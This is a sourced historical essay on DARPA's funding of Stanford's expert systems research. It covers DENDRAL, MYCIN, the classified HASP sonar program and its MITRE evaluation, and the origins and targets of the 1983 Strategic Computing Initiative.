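# DARPA funding of Stanford expert systems and the Strategic Computing Initiative

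## How did the Pentagon come to pay for expert systems research at Stanford?

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) began in 1958 as a research arm of the US Defense Department. In 1962 it set up the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) to speed the development of computers, and the office soon became a main funder of American computer research. One of the groups it supported was Stanford University's Heuristic Programming Project, led by the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, which grew into the Knowledge Systems Laboratory in the 1980s. Feigenbaum's group built the first *expert systems*, programs that solve problems in a narrow field by applying knowledge taken from human specialists. ARPA was renamed the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in 1972, and in 1983 it made expert systems central to its Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year plan to spend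 about a billion dollars on machine intelligence and its military uses.

Little of the group's early work looked military. Its best-known programs dealt with chemical samples and infected patients, and other federal agencies paid for a good deal of it. (Stanford's researchers also went on writing "ARPA" through the 1970s, whatever Congress had done to the name.)

### What the group built

Early artificial intelligence researchers had looked for problem-solving methods that would work on any subject. The Stanford group came to think that such methods were too weak for expert work, and that a program's power depended mostly on how much knowledge of its subject it contained. An expert system therefore has two parts. The *knowledge base* holds what specialists know, usually as *rules*, which are IF-THEN statements. The *inference engine* is the general-purpose software that applies those rules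 to each case.

The first of these programs, DENDRAL, dates from 1965. It works out the structure of an organic molecule from the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules up and measures the fragments. A planning stage uses chemical knowledge to draw constraints from the data, and a generator lists every structure that meets them. A testing stage then predicts the spectrometer's output for each structure and ranks the structures by how well the predictions match the data. *Proposal to the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (Feigenbaum, Lederberg and Buchanan, 1977) says that DENDRAL equalled or beat the best human experts on the families of molecules for which its builders had carefully developed the knowledge. This was the builders' own assessment in a request for funding, but they could also name Eli Lilly, Monsanto, Du Pont and Kodak among the program's users.

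MYCIN, which the group started in 1971, advised physicians on infectious diseases and had about 400 rules by 1977. One rule was, roughly, that if an organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence (0.6 out of 1) that it is *Bacteroides*. To identify an organism, the program retrieves every rule that concludes something about identity and checks each rule's conditions. If a condition, such as the gram stain, is unknown, finding it becomes a new goal with its own set of rules to try. The program asks the physician only when those rules run out. It tallies evidence for and against a hypothesis separately and takes the difference, so 0.6 in favor and 0.2 against would give 0.4. Because each conclusion comes from identifiable rules, the program can answer "why" and "how" questions by displaying them.

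MYCIN kept its medical rules separate from the program that applied them, so the group could remove them. It did so in 1975–76 and called the result EMYCIN. EMYCIN was a *shell*, an expert system without subject knowledge, to which people could add the knowledge of another field. An early trial used it to diagnose faults in a car horn. Feigenbaum and colleagues acknowledged that EMYCIN made strong assumptions about how a field's objects and rules were organized, and worked only where the new field resembled the old one in those respects.

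MYCIN also had deeper weaknesses. Two of its builders published a criticism in 1984 that a program whose rules all have the same form can't tell a chance association from a cause or a definition. Fikes and Garvey (2020) recall this criticism in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, a history of DARPA's part in this branch of AI. They add that early schemes for handling uncertainty, including MYCIN's, gave anomalous answers in some important situations.

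### A few favored centers

IPTO awarded its money with little formality. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, describes an office with a director, a few program managers and few other staff. It could approve a proposal in weeks, sometimes days. It picked eight university "centers of excellence", and most of the money went to a handful of institutions, chiefly MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, with little open competition. Allen Newell, who led AI research at Carnegie Mellon, remembered telling the agency only in general terms what he would do with a grant; after that, he said, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with".

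The case for working this way was partly that computers were huge and expensive, so they had to be concentrated somewhere, and a center with enough good people could train the next generation while it did the research. IPTO's managers also saw taking risks as their job. They expected most projects to fail and a few to succeed well enough to justify the rest. Fikes and Garvey credit the early money, "essentially unfettered by immediate applications", with starting a golden age of AI research, and they quote Newell calling the result beyond his group's "wildest imaginings". All three benefited from the funding (Fikes later worked for a company with DARPA contracts for expert systems), but Roland and Shiman report that even computer researchers outside the funded group tended to think the results worth the money.

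Critics object that concentrating money in a few rich centers deprives other places that might have become good, and that a field whose money, journals and fellowships all run through the same few departments will be slow to consider ideas those departments dislike. The office also recruited from among the people it funded. Its first director, J. C. R. Licklider, worked out the proposal for a large MIT computing project with a former MIT colleague, apparently reviewed it alone, and later went back to MIT to run it. Roland and Shiman found no serious charges of corruption, and they doubt that the pioneers were trying to enrich themselves. Their findings address the complaint about conflicts of interest better than the one about narrowness, since nobody can know what research other universities would have done with the money.

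In *Proposal to the Advanced Research Projects Agency*, McCarthy, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1973) asked for $3 million for three separate projects at Stanford over two years and two weeks, starting in June 1973. They requested $1.25 million a year for John McCarthy's artificial intelligence laboratory, about $50,000 a year for Vinton Cerf's work on computer network protocols, and $200,000 a year for Feigenbaum's expert systems project, which was roughly 13 percent of the total.

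For its share the Heuristic Programming Project offered five things:

- a program, Meta-DENDRAL, that would discover the rules of mass spectrometry for itself
- intelligent control of scientific instruments
- programs that write and debug other programs
- the working out of protein structures from x-ray data
- an assistant for forming theories of climate

None of the five tasks, as the group summarized them, had a military purpose. The climate task also fell short of the group's own criteria for choosing a field, which an appendix listed as a good theory to prune the search, a keen expert close by, and a small body of relevant facts. McCarthy and colleagues admitted that climatology had no such theory, that the experts they knew best were several hundred miles away, and that they had barely spoken to their collaborators for several months. They still asked for support, at what they called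 a relatively low level of effort. An office that trusts good researchers to choose their own direction will sometimes fund proposals as weak as this one, as well as successes like DENDRAL.

The group's later papers refer to contract DAHC-15-73-C-0435, under ARPA Order 2494 (an ARPA Order was the agency's basic contracting document). The "73" in the number suggests that this contract came out of the joint proposal.

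### Mansfield and Heilmeier

During the Vietnam War, Senator Mike Mansfield attached a provision to the 1970 defense appropriation that, in Roland and Shiman's summary, barred the Defense Department from basic research. Mansfield wanted the department to pay only for work that led directly to military applications and to leave the rest to bodies such as the National Science Foundation (NSF). Congress repealed the provision a year later, but the department continued the practices it had adopted under it. Larry Roberts, who ran IPTO until 1973, recalled more paperwork, and more development work to make the research defensible. He also recalled that the office wrote its submissions to Congress on AI to stress the possible impact and play down the theory.

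That last detail suggests that some of the early change was in how the work was described. The 1973 proposal also suggests this, since Feigenbaum's group could still propose work on proteins and climate to ARPA more than three years after Mansfield's amendment.

George Heilmeier, who directed the agency from 1975 to 1977, was harder to satisfy. He was an electrical engineer from the electronics company RCA, and he mocked the agency as "NSF West". He asked six questions of every proposal: what are the limits of current practice, what is the present state of the technology, what is new about the idea, how would one measure success, what are the milestones and "mid-term" exams, and how would he know that the work was making progress? The questions were reasonable, as Roland and Shiman say, but AI researchers weren't used to being asked them. By Heilmeier's account, a delegation told him that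 his job was to get the money to good people and not ask questions. He sharply cut speech research when it missed its targets, and backed a simulated navy command center.

The usual measure of Heilmeier's effect is the split in IPTO's budget between basic and applied research. According to Roland and Shiman, basic research received about 60 percent at the start of the 1970s and 42 percent in the budget for fiscal 1980. Heilmeier can't be credited with the whole shift away from basic research. Roland and Shiman also say that all of IPTO's money counted as basic research in the 1960s, which would mean that the larger part of the fall, from 100 percent to 60, came before he arrived. Fiscal 1980 also began two years after he left. The figures cover the whole office, including networks, so they don't show how far AI in particular had shifted. They also reflect how the office classified its work,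 and if Roberts's memory is right, the office had learned to classify with Congress in mind.

The renewal proposal of February 1977, written while Heilmeier was still director, is better evidence for Stanford. Feigenbaum and colleagues asked for $650,000 over two years, with $300,000 in the first and $350,000 in the second. (The abstract gives a starting date of July 1976, but this is apparently a mistake, since the title page and the budget both run from July 1977 to June 1979.) Before allowing for inflation, these requests were 50% and 75% more than the $200,000 a year of 1973. The group evidently didn't expect the new regime to refuse it funding.

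The tone is quite different from 1973. In a section on "technical need", the group argues that American defense systems are as much about processing information as about weapons, and that commanders have more data than they can handle. Another section lists the group's dealings with the defense world, including an all-day seminar for engineers at the National Security Agency, advice on a navy command-and-control project, and help with the successor to HASP, a program some of the group's members had built in a classified setting to interpret signals of military interest. One division of the proposed work is titled "Research in Support of Other IPTO R&D Programs". The proposal also includes dates throughout.

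In return for its money, ARPA was to get a software package called AGE, for "Attempt to Generalize", that would let outsiders build expert systems from the group's tested parts. AGE was to support programs organized like HASP by December 1977, and also programs like MYCIN by September 1978. By December 1978 it would begin to suggest which technique suited a user's problem, and by June 1979 the group would have tried it on a real application. ARPA would also get a two-volume handbook of AI, with some 200 short articles, and further work on planning, explanation and extracting rules from experts. For IPTO's other programs, the group would develop rule-based methods for interpreting images and study how scattered sensors and computers could make sense of signals without a central machine in charge.

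It is unclear how much of this was Heilmeier's doing. The proposal doesn't mention him, and it notes that earlier proposals had also reported on the group's efforts to pass techniques to others, so not all of it was new. But the milestones fit his fifth question closely. They fit his fourth less well, since most are dates by which a program or report would exist, with no score for it to reach. The group also wanted to help the agency's photo-interpretation projects, and proposed to do so by building a prototype that interpreted x-ray maps of protein crystals. Real image analysis would cost too much to start from scratch, it explained, while in crystallography it already had data, software, expertise and some NSF money. Still, proteins had been on the list in 1973, when nobody had claimed that they would help anyone read reconnaissance photographs. Heilmeier's pressure, if that is what it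 was, seems to have changed the intended use of the work more than the work itself.

### How much of the money was ARPA's?

Less than the story of a Pentagon-built technology would suggest, though the two proposals don't allow an exact share. Both name the other funders. Neither gives yearly amounts for them, so the ARPA figures have nothing to stand beside:

| Period | Asked of ARPA | Other support named, without amounts |
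|---|---|---|
| June 1973 – June 1974 | $200,000 | National Institutes of Health (NIH), NASA |
| July 1974 – June 1975 | $200,000 | NIH, NASA |
| July 1977 – June 1978 | $300,000 | NIH, NSF |
| July 1978 – June 1979 | $350,000 | NIH, NSF |

These are requests, and the agency may have paid less.

The group's descriptions of ARPA's support changed over the four years. In 1973 McCarthy and colleagues called it the "keystone" of a structure that also included a three-year NIH grant for DENDRAL, a five-year NIH salary award to Bruce Buchanan, and NASA money for Joshua Lederberg's work on instruments. By 1977 the group described ARPA's support as part of a "mosaic", and Feigenbaum and colleagues wrote that their programs had been "built to a large extent with non-ARPA support". The first description implied that the support would be hard to withdraw. The second came when ARPA was under orders to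 show results and would probably have welcomed the news that others had paid for much of the work.

The budgets are less open to that suspicion, and they support the same conclusion. In 1973 the group asked ARPA to pay half of Feigenbaum's salary. For the academic years from 1977 to 1979 it asked for 17 or 18 percent, with more in the summers. The 1973 budget included about $82,000 for computer time over two years. The 1977 budget included nothing for computer time because the ARPA project was by then running on SUMEX-AIM, a computing facility that served NIH's purposes, so NIH was in effect providing the project's computing.

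The mix of funders varied by program. ARPA supported DENDRAL first, and NIH joined later. In 1973 NIH was covering a fifth of Meta-DENDRAL, and the group hoped NIH or NSF would take over all of the project's funding after two more years. NSF paid for most of MOLGEN, a program for planning genetics experiments, and for much of the protein work. In 1975, when MYCIN had been running for about four years, the group asked ARPA for money to extend MYCIN's methods beyond medicine. The medical program continued on separate funds.

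## How did Stanford's sonar program work, and how good was it?

HASP, the classified program the group was referring to when it mentioned military signals in 1977, used sound from underwater microphones to work out which ships were in a stretch of ocean. Lawrence Roberts asked for it while he was running IPTO. A major ocean surveillance system based on conventional statistics seemed to need more computing than anyone could afford, and Roberts thought the methods of DENDRAL and ARPA's speech understanding project might do the job more cheaply. This account comes from *Signal-to-Symbol Transformation* by Nii, Anton and colleagues (1982), who built the program and are the source of most of what outsiders can learn about it.

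The Stanford group began a feasibility study in 1972 and started programming in 1973. They worked at Systems Control Technology, a company in Palo Alto, because the work was classified and the company knew the military problem. Feigenbaum was the principal investigator, and H. Penny Nii did the detailed design and much of the programming. The main source of expertise was John Miller, a recently retired military officer. HASP ended in the fall of 1975, and the company's scientists continued the work from 1976 to early 1980 under the name SIAP. One contributor to SIAP, Cordell Green, had earlier worked at ARPA on its AI program.

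While the group was asking ARPA in 1973 to support work on proteins and climate, some of its members were starting to write a program for finding submarines. In *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (Aspray, 1989), Feigenbaum recalled that at the time of the Mansfield amendment, what AI researchers knew about the military "could be put in a thimble", and that ARPA's staff took over writing the military justifications. By 1973 that was no longer quite true of his own group. Nii and colleagues don't give the cost of HASP, so ARPA's support for Stanford's researchers may have been larger than the open proposals suggest.

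### The task

The microphones, called hydrophones, lay in arrays around the edge of a region. Each array could roughly separate sound by direction and produced one channel of data for each direction. A ship's propellers, shafts and engines give off sound at steady frequencies and at multiples of them. Each steady frequency appears as a vertical line on a sonogram, a chart of frequency against time, and a trained analyst can often tell the class of a ship from its pattern of lines.

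If a channel has only one ship on it, the job is mostly to match the ship's pattern against a stored collection, and existing programs could do this with some success. The job is much harder when several ships share a channel or one ship's sound spreads across several channels. Storms and seasons change the paths that sound takes through the water, and the submarines of most interest are very quiet. In its statement to Congress for fiscal 1978, DARPA estimated that several thousand merchant ships were crossing the oceans at any time, all built for economy rather than silence.

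Skilled analysts use their ideas about which ships are present to decide which of the mixed lines belong together, rather than separating the lines first and naming the ships afterwards. HASP's builders wanted the program to work the same way.

### A design from speech research

The group first tried to "DENDRALize" the problem, which meant systematically generating possible answers and pruning those that didn't fit. They spent part of the first year showing that this wouldn't work. A chemistry program can list the molecules that a set of atoms could form, but no program could practically list the possible states of an ocean. HASP would instead have to build up its answer from fragments of evidence as they arrived.

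By the end of that year they had found a better model in Hearsay-II, a speech understanding program at Carnegie Mellon. Hearsay-II was the first *blackboard* system, in which separate modules of knowledge read and revise one shared hypothesis. Each module contributes when something it can use appears there, rather than in a fixed order. *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986) dates Hearsay-II's development from 1971 to 1976, and Carnegie Mellon's own report, *Hearsay-II*, places its successful demonstration in September 1976. Stanford had therefore finished HASP about a year before Carnegie Mellon showed that the design worked on speech. DARPA's statement for fiscal 1978 listed speech understanding among its terminated programs, but by then Stanford had already applied the design to sonar.

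HASP's shared hypothesis had five main levels:

- A *line segment* describes the sound at one frequency over about five minutes, including its strength and bandwidth.
- A *line* joins segments over time.
- A *harmonic set* groups lines that are multiples of one fundamental frequency.
- A *source* is the part of a ship that makes the sound, such as a propeller or shaft.
- A *vessel* has a class, location, speed, course and destination.

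The vessels together made up the program's version of the "situation board" on which analysts keep track of the ships in their area.

Each module held rules for getting from one level to another, usually the next one up. One rule was that if the characteristics of a harmonic set "match another set on another channel", both sets are "coming from the same source with confidence of .6". Some of the most powerful modules skipped levels, because an expert can sometimes name a class of ship from a single distinctive line. The program could also work downwards, from a suspected class of ship to the sounds it should make. Working downwards saves computation, but Nii and colleagues warn that a program working from expectations is prone to "finding what is being looked for". Most of HASP's inferences went upwards from the data.

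### The control cycle

The program had no fixed order of work. To select its next step, it kept a list of *events*, each of which was a new piece of data or a change to the hypothesis.

At the start of a cycle, the program ran any timed checks that had come due. Some ships' signatures take hours to appear, so a module could schedule another check of the same sources for a set time. The program then compared the new events with a list of expected events. For example, if an intelligence report had placed a Rose-class ship in the area (the published examples name the classes after flowers) and a sound turned up that could belong to a Rose, the program would call the module that had recorded the expectation. It then chose an event and ran the modules suited to it, starting with the most specialized. It added their changes to the event list as new events, and the cycle ended when that list was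 empty.

The program had no formal way to measure how far its hypothesis was from the truth. It treated a run of failed expectations as a sign of error, and a run of low-confidence guesses as a sign that the analysis had stalled.

### A worked example

Nii and colleagues print part of the program's hypothesis at one moment, 4 hours and 55 minutes into day 2, along with its summary of what had just changed:

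1. A new line segment doesn't seem to belong to any earlier line. The program creates Line-25 for it, places that line in a new harmonic set, Harmonic-5, and creates a new source, Source-5, to account for the set.
2. The program finds that Source-5 and another source, Source-1, fit a known ratio between a ship's shaft and its propeller. This is evidence that both belong to the same ship, Vessel-1, and the program records the connection with a weight of 0.5.
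3. The ratio also helps to identify the two sources. Source-5 could be a Cherry shaft (6.0), an Iris propeller (5.0), a Poppy shaft (4.0) or a Tulip propeller (2.0). Source-1 gains support as a Cherry propeller.
4. The program revises the class of Vessel-1. The new reading of Source-1 puts Cherry at 7.2. Once the program has also used Source-5, the weights are Cherry 8.4, Iris 6.9, Tulip 6.2 and Poppy 4.8.
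5. If Vessel-1 is a Cherry, its shaft should have a "dependency" of 6 and its propeller one of 5. (The builders don't define the term.) The program has found the 6 but not the 5, so it adds the missing value to its list of expectations.

The weights are informal scores, not probabilities. The four for Vessel-1 add up to 26.3, and a weight in another of the paper's examples is negative. Nii and colleagues don't explain how rules worth 0.3 or 0.6 lead to a score of 8.4. Cherry has the highest score, but its lead of 1.5 over Iris can't be converted into odds. The program kept all four classes under consideration and noted what evidence would help decide among them.

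Analysts wanted to see the reasons for HASP's conclusions about one vessel at a time, and only the important reasons. Displaying the rules, as MYCIN did, wasn't enough, because HASP worked on many ships at once and the steps behind any one conclusion were scattered through its history. The group had to add another module to pick out the important steps and put them in a sensible order.

### How the program did against two analysts

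People picked out the line segments and described them, and HASP worked from those descriptions rather than from the sound itself. Its builders point out that human analysts don't see the raw numbers either, since they start from a sonogram. This is a fair defense of letting a standard algorithm prepare the data, but not of having people pick out the lines, which is part of an analyst's skill.

SIAP was meant to automate that step, but its sponsor required the team to use signal-processing software that another ARPA contractor had written for a different purpose. The software smoothed away many of the clues that HASP had relied on and tended to split one wide line into several narrow ones. Some neighboring lines really were separate, so the team added a module that used what the program had already inferred about the ships to determine which lines to merge.

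MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical work for the US government, compared the program with two expert sonar analysts between December 1976 and March 1978. MITRE ran three experiments at DARPA's Acoustic Research Center, a computing facility at Moffett Field in California with access to data from several hydrophone arrays.

The first experiment used data derived from real ocean events to test whether the program could detect and classify vessels. MITRE concluded that, for a "restricted ocean scene", extraneous data didn't confuse the program and its results were comparable to an expert's. The second tested whether it could combine information from more than one array over three hours. The program's understanding of the scene was as good as one analyst's and more thorough than the other's. The third tested the new automatic front end. The program's description of the ocean was very similar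 to the analysts', but it reported significantly more contacts.

A later experiment traced the extra contacts to the imposed front end, which was still breaking up wide lines. Nii and colleagues say that additional rules for forming lines "essentially eliminated" the problem, but they give no figures from before or after the repair. DARPA hoped that better signal processing would reduce the number of aircraft flights needed to follow up detections, and phantom ships would increase it.

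The tests are still better evidence than most AI programs of the 1970s had, because MITRE hadn't built the program, the data came from a real ocean, and the opponents were experts at the job. But two analysts are a very small comparison group, and they evidently differed, since the program matched one and beat the other on the same scene. The published conclusions also cover only agreement with the analysts. They omit how many ships the program identified correctly and whether any of those were submarines, the main reason for building it. Secrecy may explain some of these omissions. The public has only excerpts of MITRE's conclusions, chosen by the program's builders, so it's hard to know what qualifications came with them.

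The results are also stronger evidence for HASP's reasoning than for the complete system. The first two experiments apparently used descriptions that people had prepared, because MITRE tested automatic extraction only in the third, where the trouble appeared. MITRE's tests best support the fairly narrow claim that, given good descriptions of the lines, the program could interpret a limited ocean scene about as well as an expert.

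Evidence for the saving in computation is weaker. Nii and colleagues estimate that their approach could cut computing costs by a factor of 100 to 1,000 compared with conventional methods. They show no calculation, and they don't say whether the figure includes the front end, or the people who did the front end's work for HASP. The argument is plausible, since information about which ships are likely to be in the area can greatly reduce how much a program has to search through noise. MITRE found that harder scenes didn't require large increases in computing, and the builders expected a deployed system to run faster than real time, but neither point establishes a hundredfold saving.

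### What came of it

SIAP ended after a real-time demonstration on real ocean data. Nii and colleagues wrote in 1982 of what would happen "if the system were deployed", which suggests it hadn't been. They also mentioned unnamed "derivatives" in which an operator could step in while the program was running. They had come to favor a program that helped analysts over one that worked alone.

In a later, undated pitch on Inknowvation's *SBIR-STTR Award* page, the navy contractor ORINCON wrote that past attempts at automated sonar classification had "generally failed", mainly because they hadn't involved enough acoustic experts, but also because their front ends were badly designed. ORINCON was selling its own system and didn't name HASP or SIAP. The complaint about front ends fits them, but the main complaint doesn't fit well, given Miller's part in the work.

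The design's later use is clearer at Stanford, where Nii carried it into AGE, the package that the Stanford Heuristic Programming Project had promised ARPA in its 1977 proposal. In that proposal, the group also reported that it had already applied HASP's basic ideas to interpreting x-ray maps of proteins. The protein program, CRYSALIS, had the same three layers of rules as HASP: specialists to make inferences, rules to choose among the specialists, and rules of strategy on top. The protein work that the group offered to ARPA's photo-interpreters was therefore more relevant to them than it looked, since its structure came from a military program.

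The group also called HASP "ground-breaking" for reasoning about events over time, and planned to bring that ability to MYCIN, whose rules dealt with a patient's condition at a single moment. HASP had gathered data from scattered sensors into one central program. The group also proposed work on systems without a central machine, and planned to simulate computers that passed tasks to one another through "contracts".

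Harmonic sets also appear in *Research on Knowledge Based Programming* (1979), a report on a project that DARPA helped oversee. The project's researchers chose programs for forming these sets as a test application for CHI, a system meant to write programs itself. The choice suggests a connection with SIAP, which was still running at the time.

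## Why did DARPA start Strategic Computing in 1983, and how much did Japan matter?

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced a ten-year program to build a "Fifth Generation" of computers with something like human intelligence. Engineers counted the earlier generations by their components, from vacuum tubes to chips that held an entire processor. The Japanese wanted better components too, but they also wanted many processors to work in parallel on logical inference, so that a computer could derive answers from stored facts and rules instead of following a fixed procedure. The project ran into the 1990s and cost more than 50 billion yen. It produced working parallel machines, but few companies wanted them because ordinary computers had improved so much by then.

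DARPA began Strategic Computing in 1983. Drafts of its plan, and the later recollections of the people who wrote and promoted it, suggest that the program was only partly an answer to Japan's computing program. Many people saw it as a response to Japan at a time when Japanese companies had already beaten American ones in consumer electronics and were gaining in memory chips.

### Kahn's proposal

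Robert Kahn, a specialist in computer networks, wanted more money for computer research well before the Japanese announcement. He made growth in IPTO's budget a condition of becoming its director in 1979, and by 1982 the budget had risen to $82 million. According to Roland and Shiman, he wanted to make up for the cuts of the 1970s and believed that microelectronics, parallel computers and AI were all close to major advances. *DARPA's Strategic Computing Program* (Nilsson, 2013) also describes expert systems as very promising by the early 1980s.

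Robert Cooper, an electrical engineer who had run a NASA space center, became DARPA's director in July 1981 and asked his staff for new ideas. Kahn proposed a large computing program to him that fall, just as Japan was unveiling its own. Roland and Shiman call the timing a coincidence. New money was also available. Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's research chief, had told Cooper that President Reagan planned to double the defense budget in five years.

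Kahn first put the plan in writing in September 1982, asking for $648 million to $730 million over six years on top of what DARPA already spent on computing. He justified the sum by citing competition with Japan. He wrote that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI technology. They had overtaken American companies in memory chips within a decade, and he called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field".

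Most of the money was for general research. Kahn's list of sixteen "generic applications", meaning software that could serve many purposes, included tools for building expert systems. He expected only one or two specific military applications to get properly under way in the six years.

### Research or products?

Cooper liked the idea but didn't think he could sell it in this form. He had sounded out members of Congress and their aides, who were friendly but told him that a request this large needed a clear, forceful case. He also thought too much of DARPA's computing money produced university studies and too little reached industry. He wanted the plan to name the military products that would result, with dates and ways to measure progress.

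Kahn expected useful products too, but he objected to specifying them in advance, which he compared to asking Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find before they set out. He argued that military uses would follow if DARPA built up the "technology base" of chips, computer designs and AI. Cooper answered that somebody deciding between $600 million and $700 million has to know what the extra $100 million would buy.

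This was much the same dispute that George Heilmeier had with AI researchers in the 1970s, and each side had identified a real danger. A team with a fixed target may spend years forcing immature technology to reach it, but without a target, the team can always describe a failing line of research as a slow one, and its funders have no good way to tell the difference.

Kahn's second version, *Strategic Computing and Survivability* (May 1983), moved partway toward Cooper's position. It described a ten-year program in two phases and named three applications: a pilot's assistant, a battle management system and an unmanned underwater vehicle. Kahn set dates for the hardware goals but not for the final AI goals. Only $130.5 million of the $689 million for the first phase, or 19 percent, would go to applications.

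Cooper still wasn't satisfied. While Kahn was in the hospital that fall, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just arrived from Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, rewrite the plan with a small team. They worked in the offices of BDM, which was preparing a bid to provide support services for the program. Kahn found the result "punchy" and "inflammatory". He agreed to supply the timelines on condition that the document name no author.

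DARPA's plan of October 28, 1983, followed Cooper's reasoning, in which applications set the requirements for AI, AI set them for computer design, and computer design set them for chips. But the budget was much closer to what Kahn had wanted. DARPA planned to spend $295 million over the first three fiscal years, including $159 million on the technology base and $48 million, or 16 percent, on applications. Most of the rest was for shared equipment and services. The initial share for applications was slightly smaller than in Kahn's May draft, though DARPA planned to increase spending on them rapidly in the late 1980s, so the budget might have reflected Cooper's priorities later.

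The compromise also meant that the teams building the applications would have to start designing them before the technology existed. According to a July 1983 version of the plan, success depended on "technological breakthroughs". Roland and Shiman point out that the final plan had no mechanism for getting research results to the application teams when they needed them.

### How much did Japan matter?

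The best evidence that Japan caused the program is Kahn's first draft, in which he gives Japan as the reason for spending so much. Some influential people were also sincerely worried. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, recalled that when he learned of the Japanese plan he "got on the horn and started screaming". Roland and Shiman report that the plan particularly bothered DeLauer.

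Much of the alarm in Congress came from *The Fifth Generation* (1983), a book by Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck. They argued that Japan was about to take over AI, as it had other American inventions, and that the United States didn't see the danger. Feigenbaum also testified to the House science committee that reasoning machines were inevitable, "the manifest destiny of computing". He recommended DARPA as one of the institutions that could respond, and compared it to Japan's trade ministry, MITI.

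Feigenbaum was not a neutral witness, because he was recommending that Congress give more money to his own sponsor to develop his own specialty. IPTO had funded his research for many years, and he had a financial interest in two young companies that worked on expert systems, Teknowledge and IntelliGenetics. He could still have been right and sincere. Other computer scientists called him "chicken little", but Congress took him more seriously. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat" and urged it to spend substantially more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year.

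Cooper later said he had played on this fear. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies", he told Roland and Shiman, adding that he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for the argument. He and Kahn had come back thinking the Japanese were far behind in AI and had chosen the wrong technical path.

These interviews took place in the 1990s, after the Fifth Generation project had disappointed people, so the interviewees may remember being calmer about Japan than they were. But evidence from 1983 fits Cooper's account. Battista complained at the time that DARPA wasn't worried. In his May draft, Kahn replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the foreign danger, although he still called the program "a fifth generation activity". The chapters of the October plan don't mention Japan, though "New-Generation" in its title obviously echoes the Japanese project's name. In those chapters,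 DARPA justified the program by military need and the technology's commercial value.

Japan made Strategic Computing much easier to fund, but it probably didn't give DARPA the idea. Kahn wanted to expand computer research in any case, and the Reagan administration was looking for advanced military technology. Without Japan, Congress might have approved a smaller program, or the same one later. Reagan signed the appropriation on December 8, 1983, about six weeks after DARPA finished the plan.

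### What the expert systems had to do

DARPA's planners began their military case for expert systems with an example from a recent war. They wrote that attackers who had the same radar as their enemy flew in groups of four and split up in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar tracked the center of the group and lost all four aircraft. The fix was logically simple, but nobody in the field could make it, and even a crash reprogramming effort at home took several days. DARPA hoped that users could change an expert system's rules as quickly as an enemy changed tactics.

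Expert systems were to serve all three applications:

- The *autonomous land vehicle*, which had replaced the underwater one, would travel up to 50 km across country, at speeds of up to 60 km/h, to look for targets and report what it found. Its expert system would plan the route, avoid obstacles and work out its position from landmarks.
- The *pilot's associate* would watch over the aircraft's systems, take over routine chores and advise on tactics.
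- The *battle management system* would help the commander of an aircraft carrier group. It would suggest what the enemy intended, propose courses of action, simulate how each might turn out and write the orders for the one the commander chose.

Clinton Kelly, a DARPA manager, helped outline these applications. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, they reflected both what Kelly and others expected Kahn's technology base to make possible and what would intrigue the armed services. If so, the "pull" of military need was partly a way to present what the researchers already hoped to build.

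DARPA measured expert systems by how many rules they contained and how many they could "fire" each second. Firing a rule meant examining it, interpreting it and responding to it in a particular situation. The figures that Roland and Shiman give for rules and firing rates match those in the plan:

| System | Rules | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Typical system of 1983 | 2,000 | 50–100 rules a second |
| Autonomous land vehicle | 6,500 | 7,000 rules a second |
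| Pilot's associate | several thousand just to monitor basic flight systems | perhaps 100 times the current rate |
| Naval battle management | 20,000 | 10 billion instructions a second |
| Final goal for expert systems | 30,000 | 12,000 rules a second |

The final goal was 15 times as many rules as a typical system had and 120 to 240 times the speed. DARPA's plan also called for expert systems to run simulations at "up to 5 times real time". At the top rate, a system would simulate 100 seconds of a battle in 20 seconds. Roland and Shiman correctly give this target as five times real time in one chapter, but give it as six in another.

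DARPA warned that the rules-per-second figures were only for comparison, since later rules would be more complex, but they give an idea of the computing power required. Firing one rule could take tens of thousands of instructions. Even at 10,000 instructions per rule, the land vehicle's 7,000 rules a second would need 70 million instructions a second, about twice the speed DARPA gave for the most powerful conventional computers of the day. The vehicle's vision would need far more. Together, its computers were supposed to occupy no more than 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt.

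Faster chips might provide the speed, but people would still have to write the rules. The medical program MYCIN had taken 20 person-years to reach 475 rules, or about 24 rules per person-year. At that pace, 30,000 rules would take about 1,260 person-years, or 126 people working for ten years. DARPA was planning research communities of at least 100 professionals for each main technology, so a single expert system of this size could have occupied a whole community for the life of the program.

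MYCIN's builders were inventing their methods as they went, so later teams could expect to work faster. But the estimate shows why DARPA wanted reusable tools. It also shows the limits of a shell, since people still have to collect the rules for each new field. The planners said the most time-consuming part of the work was getting knowledge from experts and putting it into a usable form, and they proposed software that would take in knowledge directly from experts, text and data. The 30,000-rule goal depended on that software much more than on shells.

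### The early objections

DeLauer had asked the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, to study military uses of the new computers. Joshua Lederberg, the geneticist who had helped start DENDRAL, chaired the study. DARPA paid for it, and one of the agency's program managers was its executive secretary. Feigenbaum and Nii were among those who briefed the group. Given these ties, the board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) unsurprisingly endorsed the program and called DARPA's use of three specific driving problems "absolutely right".

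The members disagreed about whether autonomous vehicles would be useful in combat, and they warned that writing 10,000 or more rules might cost more than everything else combined. Two members were more critical in their own contributions. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, thought the plan favored "the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the doable". He feared that DARPA would waste a generation of young scientists on problems that weren't ready to be solved, and proposed developing powerful microcomputers, which the market was already improving. Robert Everett, the president of MITRE, thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than it needed extra computing power.

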